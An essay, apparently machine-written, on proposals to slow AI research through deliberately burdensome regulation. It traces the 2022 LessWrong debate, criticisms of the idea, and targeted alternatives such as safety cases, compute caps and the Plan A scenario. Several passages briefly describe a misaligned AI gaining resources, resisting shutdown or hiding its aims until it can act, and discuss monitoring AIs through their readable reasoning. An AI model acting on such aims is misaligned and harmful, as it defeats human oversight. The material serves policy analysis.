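# Slowing AI research through regulatory burden: the proposals and the debate over whether they are acceptable

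## What the proposal is and where it came from

Since 2022, some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity have proposed supporting AI regulation because it is burdensome. Rules take money and time to comply with, and they create uncertainty for those who must comply. These burdens ordinarily count against a rule, but supporters of the proposal see them as the reason to want it.

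Those costs are the rule's regulatory burden. The proposal, called "obstruction by burden" here, is to back a rule because complying with it slows AI research, whatever else the rule achieves. Few people have argued for it in public. It is easy to confuse with two far more common positions, since all three can lead to a vote for the same bill.

### Three reasons for the same rule

A law could require any company planning a very large training run (the long computation that turns data into a working AI model) to get a licence first. The company would file its plans with an agency, run whatever tests the agency demands, and wait for a decision.

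A legislator might vote for this law because an untested model could help someone build a weapon or escape its makers' control, and she wants an expert review before training starts. For her, the danger justifies the law, and any slowing of AI is a side effect. Published proposals for licensing AI mostly take this form. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) bases its case on the severe risks that some models' capabilities could pose to public safety. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* compares today's AI to the age of snake-oil medicine and suggests that an agency like the FDA, which approves medicines in the United States, could build public trust. The technical name for such a scheme is approval regulation, which Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define as minimum testing requirements combined with a government licence that depends on the tests; they doubt that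 it suits the most advanced models. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser in the Trump administration, has also floated the idea, which *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opposes. People who favour safety rules usually regret the delay they cause. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, concede that some safety measures hinder innovation and look for ones that do not.

Her colleague votes for the law because he thinks AI is arriving too fast, and he says so in the debate. This is an open slowdown, a policy whose backers say publicly that they want it to slow or halt AI development. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also argues openly for holding AI back. It argues that if opponents accept that humanity would survive some realistic scenarios only by restraining AI, but still refuse to restrain it, their plan in those scenarios is to die.

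Suppose a legislator supports the law because its paperwork would keep the company from training its model for a year. She does not much care whether the tests detect anything. If she tells the public that the law protects jobs or prevents discrimination, she is also using a pretext, a public reason that is not her real one.

The text of the law is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show why each person supported it, but their reactions to an amendment might. Suppose someone finds a way to run the same tests equally well in a week instead of a year. The backer of a safety rule would gladly accept the change. The backer of an open slowdown would object and explain that he wanted the tests to take a year. The legislator who wanted the paperwork would also object, but would have to give a reason other than the delay.

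Many people hold two of these reasons at once. Obstruction by burden also does not strictly require a pretext, since someone could openly support a clumsy rule because it is clumsy. They would then be asking for an open slowdown in an unusual way. A legislature is unlikely to pass a bill on those terms, which is why the proposal keeps raising questions about honesty.

### Why anyone would want the delay

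People who want to slow AI research fear that it could lead to human extinction through an ordinary engineering failure, without malice from people or the AI. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can, and many researchers expect its successors to surpass people. Engineers train such a system by automatically adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Good scores in training do not prove that it will do what they intended once it can act freely. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help it achieve almost any goal it might end up with. If it were also more capable than the people trying to correct it, they might not get a second attempt.

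Alignment researchers try to prevent this by making AI systems do what their makers or users intend, while capabilities researchers work on making the systems more capable. People who accept the account above think capabilities research is well ahead, so they count each year that AGI is delayed as a year gained for alignment research.

Not everyone in AI safety accepts this view in so strong a form. In April 2022 a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the field debates, claimed a consensus among alignment researchers that an AGI built at that moment would almost certainly turn out badly. Another commenter replied that there was no such consensus. *Success without dignity*, a later response to that spring's pessimism, described a situation where "this could really go lots of different ways" and ordinary effort was therefore very valuable. Someone who expects alignment research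 to succeed on the present schedule has much less reason to favor delay.

### The posts of 2022

The gloom came from a LessWrong post that Eliezer Yudkowsky published at the start of April 2022. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on alignment, and the post announced that MIRI had a new strategy called "death with dignity". He thought humanity was very unlikely to survive but urged people to keep improving the odds.

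On 5 April a pseudonymous user, lc, answered with *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*. lc wrote that Israel uses missile defence against an Iranian nuclear weapon but also tries to delay the weapon through sanctions, sabotage and attempts to make Iranian scientists defect. lc argued that Israel has reason to treat each day without an Iranian bomb as a gain, and that people who believed AGI would be worse than an Iranian bomb, and who had little hope for alignment research, should think about delay in the same way.

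Despite the analogy, lc recommended only organised, polite attempts to talk capabilities researchers out of their work, not regulation. lc had tried this with EleutherAI, a non-profit collective that releases large language models (AI that generates text), by arguing with several members on their chat server for about an hour. Some of them admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing impressive results. lc thought the conversation had helped but was not sure.

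Six days later, on 11 April, Matthew Lowenstein posted *The Regulatory Option: A response to near 0% survival odds*. It took its premise from Yudkowsky's announcement and its idea from one of Yudkowsky's jokes, that government funding of AI research might be good because progress would stall. Lowenstein suggested taking the joke seriously and lobbying for an FDA for AI that would slow research through regulatory burden, because he thought regulators were bad at most things but excellent at stalling growth. He claimed no technical knowledge, offered to change careers to pursue the plan, and promised to drop it if readers showed him that it was a bad idea.

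On LessWrong's *AI Governance* page, an index of posts on the subject, lc's post has 679 points from readers' votes and Lowenstein's has 46. Votes depend on timing and good writing as well as agreement, so I would not put much weight on the gap, but it does not suggest that readers were eager for a proposal of bad regulation.

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, discussed slowing AI in an essay of 8 August 2022, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released as audio the next day. He asked readers to imagine Exxon and Greenpeace as two wings of a single "fossil fuel community", attending the same parties. He thought AI companies and AI-safety researchers had a similarly close relationship. He then laid out the argument for being less friendly. One option was for safety advocates to lobby for regulation, either because they trusted the government to regulate wisely or because they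 expected "burdensome rules that hamstring the industry". He named the European Union's ban on genetically modified organisms and American restrictions on nuclear power as precedents. Alexander did not endorse the argument, and the essay also gave reasons against slowing AI, including the fear of losing an arms race.

Those reasons prompted much of *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), the year's fullest treatment of the subject, published on 22 December. Grace observed that people in her field would cheerfully try to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, yet dismissed stopping a dangerous one as too ambitious. She had no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI research, but she objected that people answered "of course not" and stopped thinking, when a sensible first guess was "probably".

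Grace used "slowing down" broadly, to cover a general fall in the pace of progress, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to some kinds of work until researchers could be confident of their safety. Her definition therefore includes safety rules as well as open slowdowns. But she also wanted people to aim directly at slowing AI, instead of "wincing from that" and considering it only under other descriptions, as they had been. Her list of methods runs from persuading researchers to stop, through public condemnation, to regulating the production and trade of computing hardware. It does not include backing a rule for the sake of its paperwork, and her call for directness weighs against using pretexts.

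### How strong the norm was

lc's post at first called this kind of thinking "taboo", and readers objected. One had been discussing it with various people, off and on, for five years. This reader had long argued against slowing AI and had come round partly because AGI now seemed likely around 2030, where 2040 had once seemed the better guess. Another thought the idea obvious, felt no inhibition about raising it, and was puzzled that it came up so rarely. lc conceded that "taboo" was the wrong word for what had only been "a lot of weird resistance", and the post now reads "quasi-taboo". Some readers preferred the stronger term. One described a hesitation that was hard to put into words, and another an unwritten rule against making enemies of powerful groups. Grace adopted "quasi-taboo" in December, with the warning that she had only ever had a one-person view of a large community.

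People had openly discussed regulating AI for years. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk* page cites McGinnis, who argued in 2010 that governments should fund research rather than try to regulate the development of AGI, and Yampolskiy and Fox, who proposed in 2012 that review boards vet AGI research as university boards vet medical and social research. lc believed that nobody had raised delay in a LessWrong post before, but a November 2020 post, which drew 27 points, had asked whether to postpone AGI until it was safe. People seem to have avoided a narrower idea than regulation, that of openly trying to slow AI now.

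Disapproval is only one explanation for the silence. *Our current big stupid*, a later LessWrong post, claims that people worried about AI had considered it "gauche" to ask governments to outlaw dangerous systems. One commenter on the post recalled that as late as early 2023, Yudkowsky thought AI policy so hopeless that he wanted its advocates to first try banning gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them), so that they would learn how hard policy is. Another disputed the history altogether, arguing that before ChatGPT hardly anyone expected general AI soon, and politicians would not have listened. A comment under *AI Regulation is Unsafe* points to culture, suggesting that if the field had attracted national-security officials instead of Bay Area libertarians, it would have seen government as the natural place to start.

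All of this evidence comes from participants' recollections, and the participants disagree. It supports the claim that a proposal to slow AI met with discomfort and some disbelief in one community, but not that anyone enforced silence, which would be hard to reconcile with the 679 points.

### What changed, and what did not

The discomfort faded quickly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI* page, another index, lists ten posts from 2022 and eighteen from 2023, nine of which appeared between 30 March and 17 April. In one of the nine, Yudkowsky, who had recently thought policy hopeless, demanded that AI development be shut down altogether. Readers assign posts to these indexes by hand, so the counts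 are rough.

People increasingly gave their real reasons for wanting to slow AI. That April, a staff member at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI-safety work, wrote that ambitious regulation was warranted when half the experts on a technology saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A reader who had hesitated over an early draft of Grace's essay later recalled a large shift towards slowing AI as a goal around the time the essay came out, and complained that some of the new advocacy was more rhetorical than careful. *Slowing AI* (2023), a reading list by Zach Stein-Perlman, still found little research on whether or how to do it. Calls to slow AI had reached the laboratories by September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

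There is no sign that deliberately slowing AI research through regulatory burden gained the same acceptance. No laboratory, legislature or campaign group is known to have adopted the idea openly, and the index of posts on slowing AI leaves out Lowenstein's. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, from July 2023, argued that heavy regulation could make the danger worse and received 225 points, nearly five times Lowenstein's total. The index includes a post from August 2023 warning that advocacy might do net harm if it failed to explain the risk of extinction, and one from February 2024 accusing an advocate of deceptive messaging.

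Some people may well have backed AI bills in the hope that compliance would be slow and expensive. No one has said so in public, but anyone using a pretext has good reason not to announce it, so this silence is poor evidence about private motives. The written case for using regulation this way still rests largely on a forum post from April 2022.

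## The case for slowing AI research through regulatory burden

Lowenstein opened his 2022 post with a comparison from finance. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price before a set date. Its value depends partly on how long it has left to run, because an option that would be worthless today may pay off if prices have time to move. Lowenstein thought the same was true of humanity's chance of surviving AGI. Researchers had tried to improve that chance through better science, and in his view they had failed, but they could still try to get more time. His argument runs as follows:

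1. Alignment research is far behind capabilities research, so AGI built on the present schedule will almost certainly kill everyone.
2. Regulators seldom achieve their stated goals, but they reliably impede production.
3. If a product may kill everyone, impeding its production is a benefit, even when the regulator does so clumsily and at great cost.
4. People who want humanity to survive should therefore lobby for an AI agency modelled on the FDA.

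### Why a bad regulator would do

Lowenstein took his view of regulators from their critics, citing Scott Alexander's writing on the harm the FDA does by delaying medicines. Most people who hold this view want less regulation, but Lowenstein wanted to use the same regulatory failings to slow AI research.

Lowenstein would not worry about mistakes in drafting either. A legislator who wants safe medicines has to be careful, since a badly worded clause, a poor appointment or an overzealous judge could stop a company from selling insulin, but such errors don't set back someone who wants to stall an industry. Lowenstein therefore asked for vague wording, favours to special interests and arbitrary powers for officials and courts. He wanted "the stupidest possible regulation so long as it gums up the works", whereas earlier posts on LessWrong had tried to design intelligent rules that would let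 AI research continue safely.

Lowenstein gave two examples of how regulation could slow research. If an agency made DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fill out long forms about how its latest project would affect jobs, its staff would have less time for research. If courts held OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, liable for discrimination by its systems, its staff might lose a day a week to committee meetings. He considered both concerns trivial compared with extinction, but he wanted the law to address them because compliance would take up staff time.

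A sponsor who wants as many obstacles as possible can accept everyone's demands, which would also help the law pass. The sponsor of an environmental bill, by contrast, has to balance clean water against gas drilling, and each concession to one side loses votes on the other. Lowenstein proposed giving Democrats their rules on discrimination and Republicans their rules on gender identity, even if the two conflicted. This part of his plan comes closest to using pretexts, since legislators would be voting for provisions whose stated aims did not matter to the sponsor.

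He guessed that in at least 5% of the possible worlds with intrusive agencies, a sufficiently bloated bureaucracy would halt AGI indefinitely. He did not derive the figure from anything. It applies only if such an agency exists, so the chance that lobbying leads to a halt is smaller. If lobbyists had a one in ten chance of getting such an agency, the chance of a halt would be 0.5%.

### The objections he expected

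Vaniver, another LessWrong user, argued that compliance departments could not tell dangerous AI from harmless AI and would end up permitting the dangerous kind. Lowenstein replied that officials who cannot tell the difference err on the side of caution and block both.

Who is right depends on whether the law lets work go ahead while an official is undecided. A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it, so an undecided official delays the sale. If companies could instead go ahead unless an official objected, indecision would not delay them. Lowenstein's answer therefore works for the kind of agency he proposed but not for regulation in general.

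A second critic, Larks, thought regulation was politically hopeless, partly because it would set AI researchers against the people proposing it. Lowenstein was willing to accept that conflict because he wanted to slow all AI research rather than protect some good part of it. He also doubted that American regulation usually needs the consent of an industry's best experts.

Lowenstein gave two answers to the objection that China would build AGI a few years later anyway. He argued that a few more years would be an excellent result if the alternative was extinction. He also said that governments imitate one another, and he believed that Chinese regulation already borrowed heavily from America's. A reader objected that Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, had not led the United States or China to do anything similar. Another replied that California had followed it with a somewhat weaker law.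 California's law shows that governments do copy one another, but a partial copy by one state is much less than Lowenstein's second answer requires.

### The exchange with Aiyen

The sharpest criticism came from a commenter called Aiyen, who advised against the plan "in the strongest possible terms". Aiyen feared that regulation would interfere with alignment research once that research involved building real systems. Aiyen also feared that a government agency in control of a controllable superintelligence would use it under the same bad incentives that governments have now, possibly causing suffering on an enormous scale.

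Aiyen argued that the FDA kills far more people by delaying medicines than it saves, and that nuclear regulators demand ever more shielding without weighing its cost. Officials understand both subjects fairly well. The dangers of AI are harder to grasp, because a system can appear safe and productive until it develops aims that its makers did not intend. Aiyen therefore expected regulators to do at least as badly with AI.

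Another reader replied that Aiyen was comparing the two regulators with the wrong alternatives. The FDA could do more harm than good, since without it some patients would take harmful drugs but others would get good ones sooner. Without an AI regulator, the reader argued, companies would race for very large rewards with no good plan for safety, and everyone might die. An error that is intolerable in medicine could therefore be acceptable in AI. The reader also asked how regulation could backfire if its only goal was to slow AI research.

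Lowenstein conceded that his agency would lead to deaths. A start-up that might have cured Alzheimer's disease a decade before AGI would not do so, and people would suffer dementia as a result. But he noticed that the failures Aiyen listed all harmed the public by keeping useful things from being made, so the same failures would help the public if they kept something deadly from being made.

He asked Aiyen to imagine that Pfizer was almost certainly on its way to making a pill that would instantly wipe out humanity. In that case, he wrote, "the FDA is your best friend". The agency would not need to know what the pill did to delay it with the same trials and forms it requires for any other.

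The comparison supports the claim that a clumsy regulator can be valuable if the product is as dangerous as Lowenstein believed. It leaves out Aiyen's worry about alignment. To cover that, the comparison would need a second laboratory that is working on an antidote and faces the same trials and forms. Whether the FDA still helps would then depend on which laboratory it delays more.

They also disagreed about what governments would do with an AI agency. Aiyen cited Russia's war in Ukraine, China's treatment of the Uighurs and North Korea's poverty as evidence of the harm states can do. Aiyen argued that democracies behave better partly because voters can punish abuses, but that voters do not understand AI well enough to punish abuses involving it. The reader who had raised the comparison with medicine answered that a regulator can slow a technology but has neither the legal power nor the skill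 to seize and run it. Lowenstein added that governments regulate many things voters do not understand, and that permanent regulatory agencies do harm by withholding things people need, not by making atrocities their mission.

The distinction between delaying a technology and taking it over is good, and it addresses much of Aiyen's fear about an agency with the FDA's powers. It fits less well with Lowenstein's own wish for arbitrary powers and vague wording, since nobody could be sure in advance how far those powers would extend.

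He suspected that the disagreement went deeper. An AI that any human could control, even a dictator, seemed better to him than an uncontrollable one that destroyed humanity. Someone who fears permanent tyranny as much as extinction will not accept that ranking, and to them Lowenstein's agency might only replace one catastrophe with another.

### Restraint as an ordinary thing

Lowenstein offered little evidence that anyone could slow a valuable technology. Grace supplied more eight months later, while arguing for slowing AI in general. She objected to the common belief that technology follows a fixed path and that trying to leave that path would be futile and extreme. She pointed out that people make few of the machines they could make and hold back some that would be very valuable.

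Grace's examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, vaccine trials, geoengineering and human cloning. In the 1970s, biologists working with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) organised a pause in their own research and then agreed on rules for it. Many countries have held back from altering human embryos, even though they have no explicit agreement to do so and a country that went ahead might gain an advantage. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. Grace also estimated that data-protection rules and ethics review accounted for perhaps more than half of the effort on a harmless survey she worked on, though she said she might have misunderstood the rules.

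The list gives Grace's guesses about where caution has slowed things down, and in most of these cases the declared reason was safety or ethics. It is therefore better evidence that societies can restrain a technology than that a plan to restrain one by adding paperwork would work. Someone who wants only the delay may not care about the difference, because years of trials delay a medicine whatever their purpose.

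A technology can also stall without anyone trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. If neglect could delay penicillin by a decade, a deliberate obstacle might delay AI.

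Grace argued that obstacles and incentives should be judged by their size. A rule that stops half of the dangerous projects, or delays each of them by a few months, is still useful. She thought people in AI safety often treated any force as either nothing or unlimited, so that they called a regulation worthless if it missed some dangerous projects, or said a fine meant nothing beside the profits from AI. To estimate the value of a delay, she began with the fact that each extra year gives the world's eight billion people another year to make progress. The gain would be large even if only a tiny part of that time went into useful work on the problem. Governments and public opinion can also change within a year, as they did when Covid-19 spread in early 2020.

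Grace thought people in her field should treat the difficulty of slowing AI as they treated the difficulty of alignment, as a reason to work harder. She thought it was far from obvious that persuading companies and governments to wait was harder than designing a safe machine capable of taking over the world, and doing so before anyone else designed a dangerous one.

Her argument comes closest to Lowenstein's under the heading "Obstruction doesn't need discernment". She addressed the worry that ignorant regulators would write the wrong rules by arguing that ignorant regulators slow things down every day, usually without meaning to, and that a person needs to know much less about a car to break it than to make it run well. She tentatively expected even poorly aimed efforts to slow AI on balance, but she did not recommend asking for bad rules.

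In a later debate on LessWrong, a reader doubted that these examples of restraint carry over to AI. The reader argued that there is no scientific consensus on the danger, that stopping superintelligence would cost a great deal, and that countries would have to coordinate quickly, a combination found in none of the familiar cases. One respondent answered that losing future benefits is different from damaging the existing economy, and that nobody was proposing to take away the AI people already use. The respondent also called the lack of consensus a self-fulfilling objection, since a case that has not yet won support may still do so. The point about costs is fair, but some of the original doubt remains. Past restraint shows that people can hold back a valuable technology, but AI may still be harder to restrain than any of the earlier examples.

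### The rules that could create the burden

Lowenstein proposed an agency and a general attitude, but no specific legislation. Others have suggested many rules that could produce the kind of delay he wanted, nearly always for other reasons.

Licensing is the best known proposal. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of policy ideas, includes licences for whole organisations and for particular training runs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing or registration for models above a crucial level of capability. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported the idea soon afterwards. Reason's *How To Restrain the A.I. Regulators* warned that such licences might inadvertently have much the same effect as the pause that critics of AI were demanding. Lowenstein would have considered that effect a reason to support licensing.

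Pre-approval makes permission depend on a review of the product itself. Carpenter (2024) observed that many of the scholars and writers calling for regulation were worried mainly about general AI models that could threaten human existence. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) discusses pre-approval under its technical name, approval regulation, along with a scheme for classifying AI research. The paper aims to keep dangerous models from release, and it advises legislators to choose rules that courts will uphold. Someone who wanted to slow research through regulatory burden would also have reason to follow that advice. Although the uncertainty created by lawsuits could slow research too, a court that struck the rule down would end the delay.

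To slow research, an agency has to control training runs or the computers that carry them out. If companies need approval only to sell a model, they can keep training more capable ones while they wait, so a long queue at the agency may slow sales much more than research. One LessWrong user suggested making it illegal to research a chosen set of technologies without approval, and thought a burdensome bureaucracy was a tiny sacrifice for avoiding destruction. Another asked who would staff an office able to tell AGI code from other code, though Lowenstein's reply to Vaniver suggests he would have been content with officials who couldn't make that distinction.

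Ethics review would work in a similar way on a smaller scale. Yampolskiy and Fox proposed review boards for AGI research in 2012. *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like* suggests a committee to guide experiments on AI systems that may matter morally or strategically. An institutional review board (IRB) must approve a study of human subjects before it starts. The AI version need not be mandatory, however, and is meant to improve the experiments. It would hold up research only if a legislature made approval compulsory and the committees were slow.

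Lowenstein described reporting and liability most concretely, giving the examples of forms about jobs and lawsuits over discrimination. Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* also includes both among its options, listing tracking of the computing power used for large training runs and changes to companies' liability for misuse of their AI. Other advocates want reporting so that the government can see when AI is becoming dangerous and step in. Lowenstein's forms would be of little use to them because important facts might be hard to find among trivial ones.

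Data rules could slow AI by limiting the data companies can train it on. *Slowing AI* suggests policies against training on private data, on privacy or intellectual property grounds. A law that made developers buy a licence for every copyrighted text could have this effect, even if its supporters cared only about paying writers. Someone who backed the same law in order to slow AI research would be practising obstruction by burden. Stein-Perlman did not endorse every item on his list, and he left out some that he considered both unpromising and "norm-violating".

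One participant in the LessWrong debates argued that American agencies could greatly slow AI by stretching the powers they already have, if the political mood allowed it. The participant cited the ban on evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic, which an agency imposed without a new act of Congress. The Supreme Court ended that ban in 2021, so a delay imposed on AI this way could also be cut short.

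*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* compares the tools governments could use for a slowdown, but leaves open whether a slowdown is or ever will be desirable. It rejects six-month pauses, bans on new data centres and taxes on AI output as poor tools on their own. It argues instead for limits on the computing power that companies spend on research, which legislators could tighten or loosen as evidence came in. Lowenstein's plan has no such control, since a burden made of vague duties and lawsuits is hard to increase when the danger grows or to remove when it passes.

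### What the argument cannot do without

Some common criticisms miss Lowenstein's argument, which does not require that regulators understand AI, that they be honest or efficient, or that the delay be permanent. It does depend on several other claims, and if any of them is false, the conclusion does not follow.

The argument depends on AGI being very dangerous on the present schedule. Lowenstein guesses that the agency has a 5% chance of halting AGI for good. If humanity has almost no chance of survival without the agency, that 5% is nearly all gain, because the agency can hardly make things worse. If humanity has an even chance without it, and a permanent halt counts as survival, the 5% adds only 2.5 percentage points to the chance of survival, since humanity would have survived in half of those cases anyway. If the agency also lowered the chance of survival by three points in the other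 95% of cases, perhaps by hampering alignment research, that would subtract 2.85 points and leave humanity slightly worse off.

Desperate plans therefore look best to the people who are most pessimistic. Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, has argued that people who think everything is doomed should instead try not to make a mess, because their best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case drastic action could ruin a good chance.

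Compliance also has to cause delays that companies cannot easily avoid by spending more money. If a laboratory can hire lawyers to fill in the forms while its researchers carry on as before, the agency raises the laboratory's costs without slowing its research. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that on plausible forecasts future AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. Paperwork would then slow research less as AI became more capable, which is when Lowenstein would most want it to work. A compulsory wait for an official's decision would be harder to avoid through automation.

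The delay has to reach every developer close to AGI. If the leading company loses two years and its nearest unregulated rival is six months behind, AGI is delayed by only six months. The argument therefore depends on governments copying one another, as Lowenstein hopes they would, unless the regulated companies are far ahead of everyone else.

The case for delay also requires that humanity be better off for having waited. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the present speed and alignment research needs twenty. Alignment will be half finished when AGI arrives. If an agency halves the speed of both, AGI arrives in twenty years with alignment still half finished. People would have lived ten more years before AGI, and governments might have used the time well, but the scientific gap that made Lowenstein want the delay would be as wide as before. If the agency slowed alignment more than capabilities,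 the gap would be wider.

Finally, the case depends on a clumsy agency being the best delay its supporters can get. The claims about danger and time equally support an openly declared slowdown, which could target the riskiest work and spare the start-up with the Alzheimer's cure. Lowenstein preferred regulatory burden because he thought a bill with something for every faction would be easier to pass. If voters and legislators would support an open slowdown, that advantage disappears, and supporters of a clumsy agency would be accepting its extra drawbacks without gaining anything from them.

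## The case for slowing AI only through open, targeted rules

Some people who want AI slowed would oppose Lowenstein's agency even if it were achievable. They think a restriction should name the danger it addresses, be defended for its backers' real reason, and end once the danger has passed. Lowenstein's forms about jobs meet none of these conditions. Harmless and dangerous projects would both have to file them, their stated purpose would not be delay, and no advance in alignment research would give an official grounds to withdraw them.

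A restriction can be strict without costing much. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares controls on AI chips with American controls on drugs that people abuse. Factories making these drugs must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies must record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Yet a month's supply of Xanax, a controlled sedative, costs $14, and companies keep developing new versions of controlled stimulants. Such low costs would suit someone who only wants to track the chips, though Lowenstein would count them as a failure.

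A law that openly forbids attempts to build AGI could also discourage even researchers who might evade it, since most of them want to publish and to feel that society approves of their work. Filling in a form about jobs would give them no reason to doubt what they were doing.

### Which restraints could work

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote only for himself, is most hopeful about regulation within a single country. Before taking a potentially dangerous step, a company would submit a safety case, a detailed argument that the step is safe. A government body that builds no AI would check the case and keep the company's secrets. If the case met clear standards, the company could go ahead, and it would face the same test before its next step. Carlsmith thinks safety cases should be at least as detailed as those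 now required for nuclear power or commercial flight.

Lowenstein's agency could have the same legal powers, but Lowenstein would be content if no company ever passed, whereas Carlsmith wants companies to be able to pass. Carlsmith also wants alignment research, including research done by AI systems, to continue while they wait.

Carlsmith also offers a way to judge when a delay has gone on too long. Even a perfectly run delay does harm, because people die each year whom a safe superintelligence might have saved, and humanity remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He puts the yearly risk of death at about 0.75% for an average person, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on which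 loss one counts. A year of research that cuts the risk from 20% to 15% clearly justifies the delay, but a later year that cuts it only from 2% to 1.95% does not. Carlsmith expects research to meet this threshold for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades. He criticises advocates who would keep a restriction in place until someone produced a formal proof of safety.

Restraint between countries is harder, but Carlsmith thinks people exaggerate how strongly each country must want to race. Suppose a government believes that the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, joining the race lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises it from 10% to 50%. Each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a believable sign of restraint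 could change the outcome. Governments therefore have a reason to be open about slowing down, apart from any duty not to mislead. If the United States slowed its laboratories through paperwork about discrimination, China would have no evidence that the United States had chosen to wait. A government that did not believe in the danger might rush whatever its rival did.

The simplest international design is a treaty that caps the computing power used in any AI training run. Inspectors could check compliance because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and run in large data centres that use a lot of power. Some supporters would keep the restriction until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it, which might take decades.

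Carlsmith doubts that a cap could hold for so long, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. He cites an estimate that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in just over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The cap would probably slow this progress by depriving researchers of computers for experiments, and governments could lower it as methods improved. But stopping the research altogether would take surveillance that Carlsmith finds much scarier than controls on chips. He guesses that a large coalition of countries could rely on limits to computing power for a few years, and perhaps a good deal longer.

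A system of approvals is also hard to extend across borders. To judge whether an American model is safe, an international body might need to know how it works, and the United States would expect Chinese members of that body to pass the details home. Those details could then speed up secret projects. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing restraint could concentrate power in one country or coalition, and that restraint could lead democracies to lose their lead to authoritarian states. He supports serious efforts at restraint but accepts that these risks could outweigh the benefits of a particular scheme, even if some danger from AI remained.

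### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that addresses many of these difficulties. In its announcement, the group says it calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation and not a prediction. Its authors want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). One of them, Thomas Larsen, told Axios that development would then take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

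Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Astral Codex Ten. In the late 2020s, several alarming jumps in AI capability convince the American government that it is losing control. The government fears that China would overtake the United States if only the United States slowed down, so the president proposes joint regulation. China agrees because it has similar fears and, being behind, finds an enforced tie attractive.

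Neither country trusts the other, so they begin with the chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow every new one. Officials trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centres, which are hard to hide. The authors expect officials to find 98.5% of these chips. Both countries then move their chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take a year or two to get ready.

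Companies continue to train and sell AI, but only up to a capability limit that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the greatest human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres, watched by people and other AIs, and put them to work on alignment. The same precautions would not contain a superintelligence, so nobody builds one yet.

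The restriction lifts when researchers are very sure they have solved alignment, which the scenario places around 2040. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". The scenario argues against waiting much longer than necessary because arms-control treaties tend to collapse, a hidden project could eventually catch up, and better hardware will make dangerous AI easier to train in secret.

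### How much the targeting matters

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out the plan well for ten years. The estimate falls to 50% if they instead impose a harsh ten-year limit on computing power with no exception for safety research, and to 20% if there is no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and the first assumes good execution, but they show how the plan's supporters compare a careful slowdown with a crude one.

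The co-author's main reason is that time alone does not make AI safe. A uniform limit would deny alignment researchers the more capable AIs that could speed up their work. It might also leave them studying the wrong kind of system. If the world had paused before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers might have had to discard much of what they learned during the pause. A careful agreement could let companies trade some efficiency for safety. Many current models reason in text that people can read, which helps reveal bad intentions. Governments could ban models that reason in a less readable form, and companies could make up the lost performance with more computing power.

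The co-author still thinks a crude slowdown would probably be better than none. But a crude slowdown could backfire by using up the political will for a better one, or by creating an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or methods that allows a sudden jump in AI progress when the restriction ends. Plan A also risks an overhang, because it lets both countries build many more chips. *Plan A by AI 2040* describes a world where a shortage of computing power would have kept progress gradual and the risk of extinction at 10%. If the deal collapsed in that world after years of building, the extra chips could set off a much faster and more dangerous race.

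The proposed remedy is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and for China to build its own in Canada. Both governments would have to place some of their most valuable computers near a rival. If the deal failed, neither country could easily defend its data centres, so each would destroy its own before the other could seize them. Both would then return to smaller reserves agreed in advance. The remedy matters a great deal because one of the proposal's authors puts the chance that a deal would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years at about 50%.

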